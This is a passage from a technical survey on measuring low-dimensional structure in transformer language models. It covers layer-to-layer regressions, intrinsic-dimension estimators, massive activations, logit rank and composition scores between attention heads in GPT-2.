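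A better target for detecting a bottleneck at a given depth is the sum of all later updates, which is the final state minus the current one. With this target, the regression can detect a direction no matter which later layer reads it. It still misses what later tokens read from the current position through attention, so one would also have to include those tokens' updates in the target.

### What full access adds

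In a transformer, one can record every coordinate at every position, so no unrecorded variable can influence both the source and the target. The order of the layers also determines the direction of influence, because a later layer cannot change an earlier one while the model processes a given text.

The regression can still reflect a common cause. Suppose layers 3 and 7 both respond to digits, and each gets this information directly from the token embedding. A regression from layer 3's output to layer 7's output will find a predictive dimension, even if layer 7 uses nothing from layer 3's output. To check for this, one can add the embedding to the predictors, or remove layer 3's output and run the text through the model again.

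The model's weights provide another check on the regression. Suppose two coordinates always have equal values on the chosen texts and a neuron depends on only one of them. Ridge regression gives each coordinate half the weight, so it predicts that changing either one alone would affect the neuron. The neuron's input weights show that only one of the two changes would affect it.

Regression was the main evidence for a link in the brain, but it no longer is in a transformer, where researchers can examine the weights and run interventions. It is still useful for finding which of the connections that the weights allow carry much variation on real text.

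### Coordinates that are not neurons

A V1 neuron is a physical cell with a natural unit of activity, the spike, whereas one can rotate the residual stream's coordinates freely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) proves that this freedom extends to any invertible matrix in a model with skip connections but no normalisation layers. For example, one could multiply x₃ by 100 and divide every weight that multiplies it by 100. Exact ranks would not change, but a regression on the next state would now select x₃ first. Normalisation layers remove most of this freedom to stretch the stream, but they still allow rotations.

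This is relevant to a finding in *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) about the individual coordinates, or units, of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the stream before each attention step and each MLP, at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, and correlated each unit's values with its values at the next recording point. The correlations started above 0.8 in the earliest layers, increased with depth, and were consistently higher across attention steps than across MLPs. Fernando and Guitchounts find this continuity unexpected because the coordinates have no special status.

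The skip connection is enough to produce it. If an update is uncorrelated with a coordinate's current value and has s times its variance, the correlation between the old and new values is

r = 1 / √(1 + s)

An update with half the coordinate's variance gives a correlation of 0.82. The same formula holds for any direction in the stream, so a randomly rotated set of coordinates could look just as continuous. The correlations therefore don't show whether individual units matter or how many directions the next layer uses. Rotated coordinates or an untrained model would have been a useful comparison, but Fernando and Guitchounts ran a shuffled control only for a separate analysis of how each unit's value cycles through the layers.

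They also found that the mutual information between a unit's successive values, which includes nonlinear relationships, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. If two variables are jointly normal, their mutual information is −½ log(1 − r²), which rises with the strength of the correlation. So either the activations are not jointly normal or the mutual information estimate is unreliable.

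One way to avoid arbitrary scales is to judge a map by its effect on the model's predictions. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained "lenses" to reproduce the full model's next-token probabilities from an activation. Each lens transforms the activation with a single matrix and passes the result to the model's output stage. The matrix is the identity plus a correction of limited rank, which handles the skip connection much as regressing the update does.

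In GPT-2 small, a final-layer lens trained with a rank-64 correction had an error within 7% of the full-rank lens's error. The full-rank correction was not itself low-rank, though, since its best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of the sum of its squared singular values. Truncating the full-rank correction to rank 64 after training raised the error by 54%, and projecting it onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised the error more than tenfold.

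Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that two very different matrices can give almost the same predictions, because they only need to match on activations that occur, and only in ways that affect the output. The singular values of one fitted matrix are therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions the task needs. A rank-64 correction to the identity is also not a 64-dimensional bottleneck, because the identity still passes on all 768 coordinates.

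### Untrained models and unfamiliar texts

A low count in a trained model could come from the architecture alone. Running the same regression on a copy with random weights would show how much of the result depends on training. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) made a similar comparison using a matrix of a model's output scores for many combinations of openings and continuations. The matrix was close to low-rank in trained models, but did not appear to be in a checkpoint of OLMo-1b saved before any training.

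It may not be practical to train a transformer without skip connections as another control. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training failed when researchers removed the skip connections from a model with about 34 million parameters.

Because the choice of texts determines the variation, the directions also need testing on a different kind of text, not just on held-out text of the same kind. One could find the directions on encyclopaedia articles, keep them fixed, and then use computer code to refit only the weights that map those few sums to the target. If the fixed directions predict almost as well as directions fitted to code from the start, they are unlikely to be specific to encyclopaedia articles.

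### Fits between layers so far

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that runs a communication-subspace analysis from one transformer layer to another. The nearest equivalent is Whipp's regression from the input of each MLP to its output, without the skip connection. It covers GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, which all have 12 layers and a width of 768.

On held-out text, the share of variance explained by a full-rank linear map varied widely, even between neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, it was 99.6% for the third MLP and 22% for the ninth. Whipp also replaced whole MLPs with their linear maps. Replacing the second layer's MLP raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia, although the two models have the same width and activation function.

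Whipp then used reduced-rank regression to distinguish two ways of getting a high score. In some MLPs, a low-rank map was enough because a few output coordinates had most of the variance, while in others the relationship was linear across many directions. Because a few outlying coordinates could produce a high score or a low rank, Whipp also reported the median score across coordinates, which gives each one equal weight.

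The outliers also slow down training by gradient descent. One output coordinate in GPT-2's second MLP had about 100 times the median variance, and the largest variance among the directions of the MLP's input was about 30 million times the smallest. A linear map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps explained only about 25% of the variance, whereas the exact least-squares solution explained 95%, so the trained map alone would have made the MLP look much more nonlinear than it was.

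In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between successive whole layers of GPT-2, RoBERTa-base, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 2,000 Wikipedia sequences. They computed each map with the pseudoinverse, which gives the ordinary least-squares solution without a limit on rank, and counted its singular values above a small fraction of the largest. They call this count the effective rank, but it differs from the entropy-based measure of the same name.

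For GPT-2, the count was between 683 and 740 in the first three layers, dropped to 323 in the fourth, and climbed back to 756 in the last. The dip appeared every time Fu and colleagues resampled the texts. They interpret it as an information bottleneck in models that predict the next token, because RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of a gap, kept a high count throughout. But 323 is 42% of GPT-2's width, much more than the few directions a low-dimensional bottleneck would imply.

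The count also depends heavily on the threshold. In the fourth layer, it rose from 64 to 507 as the threshold fell from a tenth to a hundred-millionth of the largest singular value. At the default threshold, the count averaged 391.6 across GPT-2's layers in this test, compared with 561 in the main results. A comparison of fitting methods gave counts of only 43.9 for the pseudoinverse and 86.8 for ridge regression. Fu and colleagues argue that ridge regression inflates the rank and hides compression.

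The opposite explanation is at least as plausible. The pseudoinverse can assign very large coefficients to directions in which the stream barely varies. If the standard deviation along some direction is 0.001, and a pattern in the next layer with a standard deviation of 0.01 happens to vary with it, the fitted coefficient is 10. That direction then has a large singular value despite contributing almost nothing to the prediction, and because the threshold is relative to the largest value, fewer of the others pass it. Ridge regression shrinks such coefficients, so more singular values pass the threshold. Reduced-rank regression avoids the problem by ranking directions by the variance they predict.

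It is also unclear whether the fitted maps include the skip connection. Fu and colleagues give equations that map one layer's state to the next, which would include it, but they describe extracting the states "before residual connections". They define the unexplained part as a fraction of the output's size, yet report values from 8.92 to 38.40. If these are percentages, the maps leave about 1% to 15% of the squared output unexplained. When the researchers repeated the analysis with nonlinear features, the effective rank stayed high and the dip largely disappeared. They report no test on an untrained model or on another kind of text, so the dip is weak evidence for a bottleneck.

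*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method related to canonical correlation analysis to look for a subspace that several layers share. It finds nearly perfect alignment across the middle and late layers of several models. Some of that alignment is expected because the skip connection carries earlier activity forward unchanged.

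### From language models to brain recordings

The most thorough use of reduced-rank regression on transformer activations predicts human brain activity. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (Paris and Finn, 2026) uses recordings of people listening to a podcast, watching a film or hearing stories. Two of the data sets came from electrodes inside the skull and the third from fMRI, which measures blood flow. The regression predicts the brain's response to each word from the word's activation at one of five depths in models including GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large.

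Between 1% and 3% of the activation dimensions were enough to match the predictions from the full activations. For the podcast, the average was 20 dimensions, whereas principal components usually required hundreds. As in V1 and V2, the directions that best predict the brain therefore differ from those along which the activations vary most.

Paris and Finn used the rank at which performance reached 99% of its maximum for both the best-predicted recording sites and most of the weaker ones. This rank depended on how they treated sites with almost no predictable activity. When they set no minimum level of performance, it rose by about 1,000 for some layers.

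A randomly initialised GPT-2 predicted a surprising amount of brain activity. In the podcast data, its last layer significantly predicted activity at 90 electrodes, compared with 541 for the trained model, but in the fMRI data it predicted activity at about 284,000 locations, compared with 317,000 after training. Random weights still preserve a good deal of information about which word the person heard, and that alone may explain much of the fMRI result.

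Directions found in one group of participants worked well for a participant left out of the fit. They transferred less well between data sets, and the loss tended to be larger when the principal components of the activations also transferred badly (correlation 0.58). This suggests that part of the loss came from the change of stimulus, which is a reason to test layer-to-layer subspaces on unfamiliar kinds of text.

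The brain-predictive directions also carried information about how loud the speech was, although the language models had received only a transcript. Paris and Finn suggest this is probably because some properties of the words vary with loudness. The regression can therefore select a direction because of something the source never represented, which is a good reason to follow any layer-to-layer fit with an intervention.

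Paris and Finn leave open whether the low rank comes from coarse brain recordings or from something missing in the models. In either case, the 1–3% figure measures the overlap between the activations and a noisy target. Another transformer layer is a noiseless target, so a regression between layers could detect many weak directions that noise would hide in a brain recording.

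## How many dimensions the activations occupy at each layer

One can estimate how many dimensions a layer's activations occupy by recording its residual stream on thousands of texts and treating each vector as a point. If every point lay exactly in a ten-dimensional subspace, later layers could depend on at most ten directions of the stream at that position, so a low enough dimension would itself be a bottleneck. Real activations vary at least a little in every direction, so the count depends on how one measures it. For the middle layers of 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, published estimates range from about one dimension to about 3,700.

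### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

The participation ratio, the effective rank and the number of principal components needed to reach a given share of the variance, such as 90%, are all linear measures. They count the directions along which the activations spread. Fernando and Guitchounts found that fewer principal components account for the same share of variance in later layers of Llama 3.1 8B than in early layers.

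Intrinsic dimension, a nonlinear alternative, is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's position on a surface that may be curved. Suppose a hundred activations encode only the time of day, as an angle t, and their values are cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t and sin 50t. Over a full day, all hundred have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio is 100. But t alone determines all of them, so the points lie on a closed curve and their intrinsic dimension is 1.

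A later neuron that takes weighted sums could still use all hundred directions, and it would need most of them if it were to respond only during a single half-hour. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't imply that later layers use only a few directions.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The usual estimator comes from Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, one measures the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points have intrinsic dimension d, the fraction of them with a ratio below μ is

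F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The formula follows from the way volume grows. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. If the points are evenly spread out to the second neighbour, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it falls inside the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ, which would make the ratio larger than μ, is μ^(−d). The density of the points cancels out. Solving for the dimension gives

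d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

If five points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.15 and 1.30, the median is 1.08, so F(1.08) is about one half and d = log 2 / log 1.08 = 9.0. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which uses all five points, is their number divided by the sum of the logarithms of their ratios, or 5/0.548 = 9.1. Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution after discarding the largest 10% of the ratios, because a few isolated points can distort the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, they estimated a dimension of 6.05 using all the points and 22.16 after discarding the largest ratios.

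The estimate also depends on scale. When Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 further directions to a flat two-dimensional sheet, about 1,000 points gave the correct estimate of 2. With more points, the neighbours were closer together, so the noise grew relative to the distances between them and the estimate rose. A later extension, GRIDE, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th, so researchers can vary the scale without discarding points.

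Intrinsic dimension is harder to estimate when it is high. The median ratio of the distances from a point to its second-nearest and nearest neighbors is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so small irregularities in the data affect the estimate more as d grows. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested estimators on data of known dimension and found that they underestimate it, with an error that grows drastically as the true dimension increases.

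### A peak in the intermediate layers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied the two-neighbour estimator to transformers trained on proteins and images. They ran 25,299 protein sequences through three ESM-2 models, with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, and averaged the activations over each sequence so that every protein became one point. In the first third of the layers, the intrinsic dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32. It then fell to between 5 and 7 in all three models, although their widths ranged from 480 to 2,560. It stayed in that range for more than half the network and rose again near the output.

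The activations of three Image GPT models, which predict images pixel by pixel, peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 dimensions on 90,000 photographs. In the two larger models, the number of dimensions then fell to about 22 before a second, shallower peak. The protein models' activations best reflected distant evolutionary relationships in the layers that formed the low plateau. In those layers, about 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same superfamily, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. Valeriani and colleagues concluded that large transformers first expand the data and then compress it into a more abstract form.

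In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied text using five language models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral) with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They drew five sets of 10,000 20-word passages from each of three corpora. For each passage, they kept only the last token's vector, since only the last token can attend to the whole passage.

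The GRIDE estimator gave intrinsic dimensions in the tens at most layers, with a clear peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. The estimates stayed low when the researchers shuffled the words, and an untrained model had no peak, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. As the dimension rose, small classifiers trained on the activations became less accurate at predicting surface properties such as sentence length. By the end of the peak, the classifiers had reached roughly their best accuracy at detecting swapped words and incoherent sentences.

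Models also tended to predict text better when the peak began earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the average surprisal of the next token. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the 15 data points come from only five models.

Valeriani and colleagues associated abstract content with compression, but Cheng and colleagues with expansion. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may be partly due to methods, since Valeriani and colleagues' earlier study averaged over tokens and judged content by nearest neighbours.

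### What the estimates track

Schulte and Rügamer accept these measurements but argue that they cannot be measurements of intrinsic dimension. A function is Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their inputs. Such a function can bend or fold a sheet but can't turn it into a solid block, so it never raises the true intrinsic dimension. Nearly all layers in common use are Lipschitz, so the true dimension can only fall or stay the same with depth, which rules out a rise towards a peak. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary yields at most countably many separate points.

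In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise in estimated dimension to changes in the distances between passages. Through the early layers, a passage's near and far neighbours moved away from it by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards 1 and raised the estimates. The estimates closely followed a linear measure, the entropy of the variance along principal directions.

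Both sides can be right, as the example of a thin strip shows. Suppose 100 points lie on a strip of length 1 and width 0.001. The typical gap between neighbours is about 0.01, much more than the width, so the estimator returns about 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 1,000, the estimator returns about 2, although the strip had two dimensions all along. The rise reflects a real change in how the points spread, and Facco and colleagues meant their estimator to count the directions that matter at a given scale. But anyone who took the first estimate as evidence of a one-dimensional bottleneck would have missed a direction that the next layer amplified.

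The choice of words also affects the estimate. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, varied the number of different final nouns in sets of 10,000 passages. Activations for the same word lie close together, so if each word occurs more often than k, the number of neighbours the estimator uses, the estimate describes how context changes the activations for one word. If each word occurs less often, it describes how words differ. As words are added, the estimate falls until there are N/k distinct words for N passages (about 78 for 10,000 passages and k = 128), then rises.

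In Qwen3-8B, nouns seemed to occupy many more dimensions than prepositions, but when Osman and colleagues limited both to 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher estimate. The passages in Cheng and colleagues' study ended at an arbitrary word, so they probably mixed large clusters for words like "the" with many isolated rare words. This mixture is the same at every layer, so it couldn't produce a peak by itself. But the clusters loosen in the last layers, which might contribute to the second, smaller peak near the output.

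*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the paths activations follow during reasoning have an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 across subjects and model sizes, while linear measures of the same paths varied widely. The intrinsic dimension may have stayed in this range partly because the estimators substantially underestimate high dimensions.

### A few very large coordinates

Massive activations are a more serious problem for linear measures. These are values in a handful of coordinates that, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size in trained transformers. They occur at a single token position, usually the first, and barely change from one text to another.

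Suppose 4,095 coordinates vary independently with variance 1, and one more coordinate is 1,000 for the first token of every 100-token text and 0 for all other tokens. That coordinate carries no information about the text, but its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, which is 71% of the total. The participation ratio is 2.0. Excluding the first tokens raises it to 4,095.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version for the matrix whose rows are the activations of one text's tokens. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, the largest singular value satisfies

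σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the other vectors line up with the first. The squared singular values add up to M + R, so a large enough M forces nearly all of the total into one direction. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 99 others, its direction has at least 99.99%.

To test the cause in Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The entropy of the squared singular values then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, whereas it normally falls to 0.02. Removing it also stopped attention heads from focusing on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink, which lets a head add almost nothing to the residual stream.

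Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a phase of compressed computation that lasts from about 20% to 85% of the way through a model. Their theorem supports a more modest reading. They found that αR was small compared with M in these layers, so the entropy would be low however widely the other tokens' vectors were spread, and it can't show that their spread narrowed.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token sometimes lowers this share sharply. It fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B, where large activations evidently occur at other positions too.

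*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports the same split between models. Models with very large activation values in the middle layers needed one or two components to explain 50–90% of the variance, while the others needed hundreds. The paper places Llama 3 8B in the second group, with values no higher than 30 to 40, most likely because the measurements left out the first token.

The error also affects any method evaluated by variance explained. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. Their autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

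Large coordinates can still be important to the model. When Wang removed the top two components from GPT-2, its predictions became far worse. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes a separate group of outlier coordinates in the last layer. They are less extreme than massive activations, don't depend on special positions, and make the model more likely to predict common words.

### Expansion and compression in the same layers

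Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension of the activations peaks in roughly the same layers of Llama 3 8B where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the activations compressed to almost a single dimension. The two studies measured the dimension of different sets of vectors.

| Study | Points in the cloud | Measure | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Average over each sequence | Two nearest neighbours | Low, after an early peak |
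| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of many texts | GRIDE | High |
| Schulte and Rügamer | Last token of many texts | GRIDE and entropy of variance | High, after an early rise |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Every token of one text | Entropy of squared singular values | Close to one dimension |

The choice of tokens matters more to this disagreement than whether the measure is linear or nonlinear. The first token's vector is huge, and it is included when a study uses all the tokens in a text but not when it uses only last tokens. Schulte and Rügamer's entropy also rises, even though it is a linear measure.

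Subtracting the mean also affects the result, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues did not subtract it. In Pythia 6.9B, the last-token vectors of different texts have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. If these vectors were all the same length, about 80% of their total squared length would lie along their shared mean, which would appear as one dominant dimension unless it was subtracted. The dip that Fu and colleagues found in GPT-2's fourth layer comes from a different measurement, the rank of a fitted map between layers.

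### How many of the dimensions the model needs

An expansion or compression does not show which directions later layers use. The extra dimensions at a peak might be private directions, and the directions that matter might account for very little of the variance, as in the three-coordinate stream. Finding out requires removing dimensions and measuring how the predictions change.

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of activations at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 10 million vectors each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, subtracted the means, and excluded vectors of extreme length, which would remove most massive activations. The effective rank was about 60% of the width for the attention output and about 90%, or roughly 3,700 dimensions, for the MLP output and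 the residual stream. These figures use unsquared singular values, which give a higher effective rank than squared ones. The attention output also had a lower effective rank than the other two in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

Another test kept only the largest components of the activations and measured how much this restored of the predictive ability the model loses when those activations are set to zero. Restoring 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output (about 1,600), 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream.

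Wang and colleagues attribute the low rank of attention's output mainly to the matrix that projects the heads' results back into the residual stream. Each head writes to its own small subspace, and these subspaces overlap. The bottleneck is mild because the output still occupies 1,600 dimensions. It also limits only what attention adds, since the skip connection carries the whole stream past it.

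The 96.9% figure for the stream is better evidence against a low-dimensional bottleneck at that depth than any count of occupied dimensions. Its one weakness is that the researchers ranked the components by size. If later layers depended on a few directions with small variance, those directions would be among the last restored, and the percentage would be high even though a small, well-chosen subspace could be enough for those layers.

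### The rank of the model's predictions

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (ICLR 2026) looks for low-dimensional structure in a model's outputs rather than its layers. It studies a matrix of logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Each row corresponds to a history h, which is an opening piece of text, and each column to a future f paired with a candidate token z. The entry is the logit of z after the model has read h followed by f, minus the average logit over all tokens. The experiments used up to 10,000 histories and futures, with 50 likely tokens for each future.

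For a single future, such as the empty one, the rank can't exceed the model's width, because the model computes all its logits from one final vector. The architecture doesn't impose that limit across many futures. Yet the singular values fell steadily in OLMo-7b, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). In an untrained OLMo-1b they fell more slowly, at about i^(−0.37).

If the singular values decay with an exponent above one half, their squares have a finite sum however large the matrix grows, so a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy. But the exponent of 0.536 is only just above one half. If the pattern continued exactly in an infinite matrix, capturing half of the sum of squares would take a rank of around 9,000, and capturing 90% would take a rank of more than ten trillion. "Low rank" here means low compared with the astronomical number of possible texts. Predicted probabilities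 may need fewer dimensions than this, because large errors in the logits of unlikely tokens hardly change the probabilities.

The researchers also used the structure to generate text. They expressed a target opening's row as a weighted sum of other openings' rows, then generated each new token from the same weighted sum of the logits the model gave after those other openings. With OLMo-1b, they tried 50 Wikipedia openings and generated five 15-token continuations for each.

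The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those from an earlier training checkpoint, from the model with a shortened context, or from weights fitted only to the next token. This held even when the other openings were random jumbles of tokens, although the match was worse. The continuations still usually reflected the target's content. However, the method depends on the target, because fitting the weights requires the model's logits for the target followed by many unrelated futures.

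If the logits had rank exactly r at every point in a text, a much simpler model could make the same predictions. Its entire memory of the text so far would be r numbers, which it would multiply by a matrix specific to each new token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence. Those r numbers would be a bottleneck between past and future text, whereas a transformer spreads its memory over the residual streams at every earlier position. The logits can therefore have low rank even if the layers use the full width of the stream.

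## Channels that can be read from the weights

A trained model's weights limit what one component can pass to another. They are the same for every text, whereas regressions between layers and measurements of dimension depend on which texts the researcher chooses. One component writes to the residual stream through a matrix, and a later component reads from it through another. Researchers can compare the two matrices, without running the model, to see which parts of the first component's output the second could respond to.

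Suppose the earlier component, the writer, adds to the stream through a matrix W, and the later component, the reader, takes its input through a matrix R. For an input z, the writer adds Wz to the stream, and the reader receives RWz along with everything other components have written. The product RW therefore describes the possible channel between the two. If RW is zero, the reader can't respond to the writer directly. If RW has rank 2, the writer can affect the reader in only two independent ways. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the rank is normally the full 64, so researchers instead measure how well the two matrices align.

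### The composition score

The usual measure is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced for pairs of heads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Dividing by the norms of R and W removes the effect of their size, so C lies between 0 and 1. Wang calls C the coupling coefficient and applies it to neurons and embedding matrices as well as heads.

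For two neurons, R and W are single vectors, and C can be calculated by hand. In a stream with three coordinates, suppose the writer adds multiples of w = (0, 3, 4) and the reader takes the dot product of the stream with r = (2, 1, 2). Then r·w = 0 + 3 + 8 = 11, w has length 5 and r has length 3, so C = 11/15 = 0.73. This is the cosine of the angle between w and r, which is 43 degrees. A writer with w = (1, 0, −1) would score 0, because its two contributions to the reader's dot product cancel.

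Matrices of higher rank have several input and output directions, and C² is a weighted average over all pairs of them:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's total squared gain in its k-th input direction, q_l is the same share for the writer's l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between these two directions. For example, a writer with two output directions and gains of 2 and 1 has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. A neuron that reads exactly along the first direction gives C² = 0.8, or C = 0.89, and one that reads along the second gives C² = 0.2, or C = 0.45.

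The formula also gives the chance level. The squared cosines between any direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine between that direction and a random one averages 1/d. Since C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, its expected value for a randomly oriented pair is 1/d regardless of the gains. This corresponds to a C of about 0.036 for GPT-2 small and about 0.016 for a model with a width of 4,096.

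C reaches 1 only if R and W both have rank one and share a direction, so it does not count the dimensions of a channel. If both were the identity matrix, the reader would receive everything the writer sent, yet C² would be 1/d, the chance level. The table gives C for two GPT-2 heads whose 64 directions all have equal gains.

| Overlap between what the writer writes and the reader reads | C |
|---|---|
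| None | 0 |
| Random | 0.036 |
| One direction in common, the other 63 random | 0.039 |
| All 64 directions in common | 0.125 |

A perfect one-dimensional channel between these heads would hardly change the score. If the gains are unequal, a score of 0.125 could come from one strong shared direction or from dozens of weaker ones.

### Queries, keys and values

An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. The later head scores each pair of positions by combining the two streams with its query-key matrix:

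score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

Here x_i is the stream at the position that attends and x_j is the stream at the position it might attend to. In query composition, the earlier head writes to x_i and changes the later head's query. In key composition, it writes to x_j and changes the later head's key. In value composition, it changes the information that the later head moves. The earlier head's matrix is its W_OV in every case. The later head's matrix is the transpose of W_QK for query composition, W_QK for key composition, and W_OV for value composition.

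Key composition makes induction possible. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. At "Potter", a previous-token head records that the preceding token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", an induction head uses that record to attend to "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

The reader is W_QK, not just the key matrix W_K, because attention needs a match between a query and a key. If W_K strongly reads a direction that no query matches, W_QK gives that direction a gain of almost zero. An earlier head may also write to both the query and key positions, which adds a term with the head's output on both sides of W_QK. Wang proves that the score for this term can't exceed either the query score or the key score, so those two scores are enough to rule out a link.

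Layer normalisation causes less trouble here than in experiments that remove part of the stream. Most of it is a fixed linear map, which Wang multiplies into the reader's matrix. Only one scaling factor per position depends on the text. It scales all of a reader's inputs equally, so it doesn't affect which writer has the highest score, but it does make the strength of a path through several components uncertain.

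### Splitting heads into one-dimensional parts

Merullo and colleagues tested the composition score on heads that other researchers had shown to be connected through intervention experiments. GPT-2 small usually completes "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has appeared before. Four inhibition heads read this signal and reduce the attention to "John" of a mover head, which copies names to the output. The duplicate-token head affects the inhibition heads through value composition, and the inhibition heads affect the mover head through query composition.

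The score for whole heads was too noisy to identify these links. Pairs of heads that interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. This makes sense if the channels are narrow, because a single shared direction among 64 is easy to miss. Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each of the 64 singular-value components of a head's W_OV separately. For the heads in the table, a writer's component that matched one of the reader's directions would score 0.125, and the others around 0.036.

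When paired with the mover head, one component of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the inhibition head's average component. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and the duplicate-token head had two. On long sequences of random tokens, those two components separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

Merullo and colleagues tested key composition between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5, and found no component with an outlying score like those for queries and values. They don't explain the difference, but it might come from how much information each head sends. A duplicate-token head's output has to encode only whether a token is a repeat, and an inhibition head's output only whether to suppress the first name or the second. A previous-token head's output has to encode which of tens of thousands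 of tokens came before, and that would be hard to fit into one or two dimensions. If this is right, narrow channels are typical of simple signals and not of links between heads in general, but one pair of heads is too little evidence to settle it.

Merullo and colleagues tested the components by setting one singular value at a time to zero. They measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the component with the highest composition score usually reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, but it had little effect for one of the four inhibition heads.

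In another test, they kept only one component in each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the component with the highest composition score, and to 0.04 when they kept the one with the largest singular value. A head's strongest output direction can therefore be nearly irrelevant to a particular later head that reads from it, much as the largest fluctuations in V1 predicted V2 activity poorly.

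The researchers also swapped the activity in the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. The model's preference for the correct name fell by 97.5%, leaving the two names almost level on average, and its answer switched in 35% of cases. The channel's directions came from the weights without any training, but they did nearly as well as a direction that other researchers had trained specifically for this task, which reduced the preference by 111.5% and switched 45.1% of the answers.

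### A three-dimensional index for lists

Merullo and colleagues next tested whether the same channel could select among more than two items. Their prompts named 3 to 20 objects to buy, then listed all but one in a shuffled order, and the model had to supply the missing object. GPT-2 became less accurate as the lists grew, and it tended to choose the last object regardless of which one was missing.

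Changing one inhibition component could direct the mover head to the first or last object, but not to every object in between. The researchers then varied three components together, from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object received the most attention at each point. The resulting space had one region for the first object, one for the last, and a wedge for each object between them. With nine or ten objects, the wedges became narrow and began to break up.

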